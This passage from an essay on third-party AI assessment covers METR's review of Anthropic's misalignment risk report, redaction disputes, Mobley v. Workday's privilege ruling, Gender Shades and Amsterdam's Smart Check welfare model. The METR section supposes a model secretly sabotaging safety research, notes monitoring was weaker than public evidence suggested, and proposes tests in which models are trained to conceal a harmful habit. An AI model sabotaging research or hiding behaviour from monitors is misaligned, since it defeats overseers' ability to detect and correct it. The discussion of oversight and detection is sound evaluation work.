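CDT, the civil-liberties group, is more worried about what such schemes would leave out. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law as too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. The companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that tests often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that people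 disagree about which risks matter most.

By CDT's conditions, Illinois's law has a weakness. If the hiring vendor used a frontier model that rated women's résumés lower than those of equally qualified men, millions of applicants might be affected. The Illinois auditor would still have no reason to look for the problem, because discrimination isn't a catastrophic risk under the Act. Audits of frontier developers therefore cannot replace audits of hiring software, even when both involve the same model.

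### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work for Anthropic shows what a careful outsider can do before any of these rules apply. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. METR reviewed the section on *misalignment*, which is when a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. For example, a model might secretly sabotage safety research while appearing to help with it.

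Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment it already knew about would probably do little harm. It thought it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic expected that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit most kinds of damage. The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment, which is weak evidence on whether Claude can be trusted.

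METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes but altered no conclusions.

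Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

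An engineer might similarly agree that a bridge is safe this year because no heavy lorries use it, while doubting that the inspectors would notice a crack. That conclusion would no longer be reassuring if heavy lorries started using the bridge. METR published its review on 20 October, three months after the date the report covered. It had already published its evaluation of the newer Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

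Examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report also led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about one of Anthropic's main safeguards, and could not have discovered this without METR.

A yes-or-no audit would have left out most of this. If the criterion had been whether the risk was low, Anthropic would have passed. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives both parts of the finding, that METR questioned the method but affirmed that risk was low. A company promoting its model might have reported only the second part.

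METR judged whether an argument was convincing and had no fixed criteria, so its review was not an audit in the sense used here. An Illinois auditor will have the more definite task of checking whether the developer did what the Act and its framework require. That auditor could correctly report full compliance even where METR would find the developer's evidence inadequate. Illinois requires only a judgement about compliance, though METR's kind of judgement is closer to what the public wants to know.

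### More access, less to publish

On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced a different arrangement. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, and kept no veto over their risk analysis. The October review had started before this and did not benefit from it.

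The first results came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI has sped up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Over about two months, METR's terms changed like this:

| Published | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
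|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's answers and benchmark scores, an interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Review and edit it |
| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal risk report | Redact or veto it, though it did neither |
| 5 November, on research speed | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, which it did heavily |

METR therefore had the most access when it could share the least with its readers. Hiring vendors also cite the need for secrecy, but pymetrics could let researchers publish their findings about its code without helping anyone do harm. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Removing it protects Anthropic's business and may also protect the public, if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. An outsider can't easily tell which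 reason applies to a particular redaction.

METR had negotiated a partial remedy, the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them significantly. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Illinois's Act instead requires the developer to describe the character of each redaction and justify it. It would be better to let the auditor read the redacted version before publication and add a statement on whether it is misleading. Auditors could do this easily, as Anthropic had already given METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

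The wording of the August report shows why such a statement would help. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

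The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two. An employer would mislead its readers in the same way if it reported only that its impact ratio was "above 0.8" when the ratio was 0.81 and based on 50 people. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

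Employee-like access also risks making evaluators less independent. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to see problems as the staff do, and Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement. So far METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, which is better evidence of independence than a policy would be. However, only a few weeks of work under the new terms are public.

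### Would the earlier remedies work?

Assigning evaluators centrally would be harder than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. A lottery among two or three qualified evaluators would not prevent much opinion shopping, and a developer might refuse to show its most valuable secrets to an evaluator it had not chosen. A central fund would be easy to set up because these companies are few and rich, but it would not help evaluators who already work unpaid.

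A legal right of access would help evaluators more, because they could then criticise a developer without fear of being shut out. Illinois gives auditors this right but lets the developer choose a different auditor the next year. Legislators could partly fix this by having auditors appointed for several years and making the developer justify any early dismissal to the attorney general. A few officials with suitable security clearance should also read the full report. They would need the technical knowledge that New York's consumer department lacked.

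The test with planted faults may be the most useful idea to borrow. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and an overseer could measure this directly by having one team train models to conceal a harmful habit and asking another team to find it. If the second team found the habit in nine models out of ten, its failure to find anything in a new model would be fairly reassuring, but it would mean very little if the team had found the habit in only two. Even a high score would need some caution, because a fault planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose unintentionally in training.

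## Do clients act on what they are told?

Finding faults in a system helps nobody if the client fixes none of them. Hasan and colleagues warn that without serious commitment from the client, an assessment and its advice "may come to nothing". They do not report how many of their own clients followed their advice.

### From a finding to a repair

Suppose the consultancy tells the vendor of the résumé-ranking program that the program wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in group B but only 10% in group A, and that recruiters misread a score of 70 as a 70% chance of success. The report goes to the head of compliance, who ordered it but cannot change the model. The engineers can, but retraining would delay a release that customers are waiting for. The sales team could warn recruiters about the scores, but would have to admit that customers have been misreading them for two years. Each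 department can plausibly say that another should fix the problem.

Hasan and colleagues say that organisations often lack the structure to carry out even modest recommendations. The client therefore needs a plan that assigns each task to the department able to do it, and senior officers who will order the changes. Hasan and colleagues don't discuss who should pay, but the same officers would probably have to decide, because an engineering team is unlikely to offer its own budget to fix a fault that compliance found.

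They also want someone to be permanently responsible for AI ethics, such as a chief AI ethics officer or a committee. Whoever takes the role needs authority, some independence, and enough technical language to talk to developers, and must look beyond legal compliance. A compliance officer might ignore the misread scores because no law forbids confusing scores. But the role could do harm without the power to delay a release, because other departments could then send every ethical problem to someone unable to fix it.

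The vendor needs to explain its scores better so that recruiters stop misreading them, but Hasan and colleagues doubt that a long disclosure would help, because users often ignore or misunderstand such documents. They recommend training staff for their particular jobs, with clear limits on what is acceptable, and having those staff train the client's customers. Some users may need a short training module before they can use the product. The vendor could make recruiters answer a question about what a score means before they see their first ranking. This costs much less than retraining the model, so a vendor might do only this, leave group B's problem unfixed, and still truthfully announce that it had acted on the assessment.

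Someone also has to test the repair, a step missing from Hasan and colleagues' procedure. Testing the new model on new résumés chosen by someone other than the engineers would be better than reusing the same 100 from group B. The engineers may have adjusted the model until it did well on those 100, so even if it now wrongly rejects only 10 of them, it could still fail on others.

### Why a client may prefer not to know

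In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. A rejected applicant from group B could use the consultancy's report to show that the program was unfair and that the vendor knew. The report would hurt the vendor most if the vendor had read it and done nothing. This helps explain why lawyers advised companies not to look for problems they may be unable to fix, the advice that lost O'Neil so many jobs. But not knowing about a problem only partly protects a company, because US discrimination law can apply to a hiring method that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to.

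A company can also test for bias and try to keep the results out of court through *attorney-client privilege*, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The leading dispute over this is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates against people who are African American, disabled or over 40. The court has not decided whether it does.

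The Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) records that Mobley asked for Workday's internal audit documents and data, and that Workday claimed privilege. The plaintiffs were still waiting for the audit documents the following January. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), the judge noted strong evidence that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months, so Workday was not the only cause of the delay.

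In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold the data, code and results of its bias tests. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Beeler relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that no regulator had received the results.

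The plaintiffs had argued that privilege covers communications, not facts. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the court accepted the principle but thought that lawyers' choices about what data to compile and how to analyse it could reveal their legal thinking. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up its privilege by mentioning the tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that saying outside the lawsuit that the tests existed was not enough. District Judge Rita Lin let the ruling stand in June.

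Workday can therefore say publicly that it tests for bias without telling applicants what it found. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, calls the ruling a roadmap for other companies and advises them to put lawyers in charge of the data and methods from the start. It also warns that companies may have to hand over the data if they use favourable results to defend themselves in court, and that routine compliance tests are unlikely to qualify for protection. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

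There is a reasonable case for this protection, since a company that expects its tests to become evidence against it may not run any. Workday kept the privilege partly by showing the tests only to people who needed them to give legal advice, and these may not include the engineers who could correct a model. An ethical risk assessment fits these conditions badly because its purpose is to improve the product. The more widely a vendor shares the findings so that staff can act on them, the harder it will probably be to keep them privileged. Lawyers could keep the report to themselves and tell the engineers only to remove school names from the model, but the engineers would then have no figures to check the repair against.

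Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data, according to Maatman and colleagues. But the judge ordered Workday to produce federal filings on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

In November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery did not include it. The plaintiffs are trying to prove bias with incomplete data, and Workday's own tests remain private.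 The court will hear the arguments in March 2027.

### What changed after researchers named companies

The best-known evidence that publication leads to repairs comes from face-analysis software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified gender in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

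Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First test, 2017 | Second test, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
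| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

These figures are old and don't describe current products. They show that the three named companies improved a great deal in little more than a year, but they are weaker evidence that publication was the cause. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so those two might also have been improving without being named, from an even worse start. The researchers had not chosen at random which companies to name. They also used the same photographs both times, so a company could have improved more on those photographs than on others.

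*Saving Face* (2020) tested products on a different set of faces. Companies that researchers had already audited had smaller gaps between groups, which suggests that the repairs were not limited to the original photographs. However, Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them, and both had released new versions after those results came out. *Saving Face* infers that companies may repair only what outsiders have publicly measured, and questions whether improving at this task was the most ethical goal.

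A hiring software vendor that knows the next public test will compare men and women may correct the gap between them and ignore gaps related to age or disability. Auditors could keep some of their tests secret, as the Northeastern University team did with pymetrics.

Companies sometimes withdraw an algorithm instead of repairing it. Verma and colleagues describe how outside researchers and Twitter's own staff confirmed that Twitter's image-cropping software favoured white faces. Twitter acknowledged the bias and stopped using the software for most image previews. Because outsiders had also found the bias, it is hard to know what Twitter would have done if only its staff had known.

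### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers were already doing this, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. During an investigation, investigators could demand an applicant's bank statements or visit their home. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained several versions of the model from the city and studied them with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests.

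Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had claimed benefits before. It left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and decided to count it as fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of every group.

By that definition, the first model was biased against applicants without Dutch nationality, because it wrongly flagged 17.7% of them, compared with 13.7% of Dutch applicants. A second measure is the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly. This was 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for others, so by this measure the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

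The direction of the bias changed from stage to stage:

| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and non-Western ones almost twice as likely as Western ones | Men 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Rates almost equal | Still wrongly flagged men more often |
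| Pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged |

To correct the first model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Applications that had needed investigation counted for less if the applicant was non-Western and for more if the applicant was Western. The city did the reverse for applications that had not needed investigation. This nearly closed the gap by nationality, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at.

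The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse's description of its methods, the model replaced the caseworkers' check from June to August. If Lighthouse is right, the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications.

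Smart Check flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse thinks the threshold for flagging someone was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse has no similarly simple explanation for why the bias changed direction.

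Chance may be part of the explanation. To use invented rates, suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, which is 22% more. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was suitably cautious in concluding that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate.

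### The council that objected first

The city had consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. It first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. In March 2022, before the city had its first test results, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also called the model disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

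Most of the council's objections did not depend on the model's accuracy, though De Koning may have been right that there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. A bias test could not settle whether the city should use people's past behaviour to decide whom to suspect. Anke van der Vliet, a member, said the council had wanted to know whether the program would be to her advantage or disadvantage. Members and other advocates thought the city should have worked on the cost of living and the burden of paperwork instead.

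In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's staff had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city acted on its findings, and may have found this easier than a vendor would. It had no customers for the program and lost no revenue by dropping it. It had also told residents in a public register that it would judge after the pilot whether the new method was better for them (City of Amsterdam). The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over false accusations of childcare-benefit fraud, in which an algorithm had played a part. Groot Wassink later said that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The journalists' story did not appear until 2025, so the prospect of criticism was apparently enough to make the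 city act.

But the city has been slower to act on what it learned about its own staff. After dropping Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Correcting caseworkers' judgement would be harder than switching off a program, because it would take years and might offend them.

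### Private advice or publication?

Publishing findings puts pressure on a client that private advice does not. It works best when outsiders can test a product without permission, as they could with face-analysis software. A hiring vendor can refuse to give assessors access, and has more reason to refuse if they will publish their findings. Employers in New York could also respond to a bad audit by not posting it. Private assessors may see more, but they must then rely on the client's willingness to act on what they find.

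An assessor can combine the two by giving the client time to make repairs before publishing. The pymetrics contract allowed 30 days, which might be enough to rewrite the instructions for recruiters but not to retrain a model and test it on new résumés. The assessor could set a longer deadline for difficult repairs, then publish any faults that remain. Few vendors would sign such a contract unless a large customer or a law required it.

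Nobody can say how often vendors fix the faults that assessors privately report to them, because almost everyone involved has a reason to keep quiet. Hasan and colleagues, for example, were not free to describe real cases. A vendor that disclosed a repair would be admitting that the fault had existed, which could encourage rejected applicants to sue. A vendor that ignored its assessors has even less reason to mention it. The assessors may not know what happened after they delivered the report.

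The known successes are therefore mostly public ones, which may make publication look more effective than it is compared with private assessment. If nine out of ten private clients fixed the faults their assessors found, outsiders would see about as much evidence of it as if one in ten did.

Assessors could collect better evidence without naming their clients. They could count how many serious faults they reported, how many the client repaired within a year, and how many of those repairs someone tested on new data. A firm with few clients might reveal who they are by publishing these figures, so several firms could send their figures to a university to combine. Each contract would need to allow the assessor one return visit, and the client's managers would know from the start that the assessor would return to ask what they had done.
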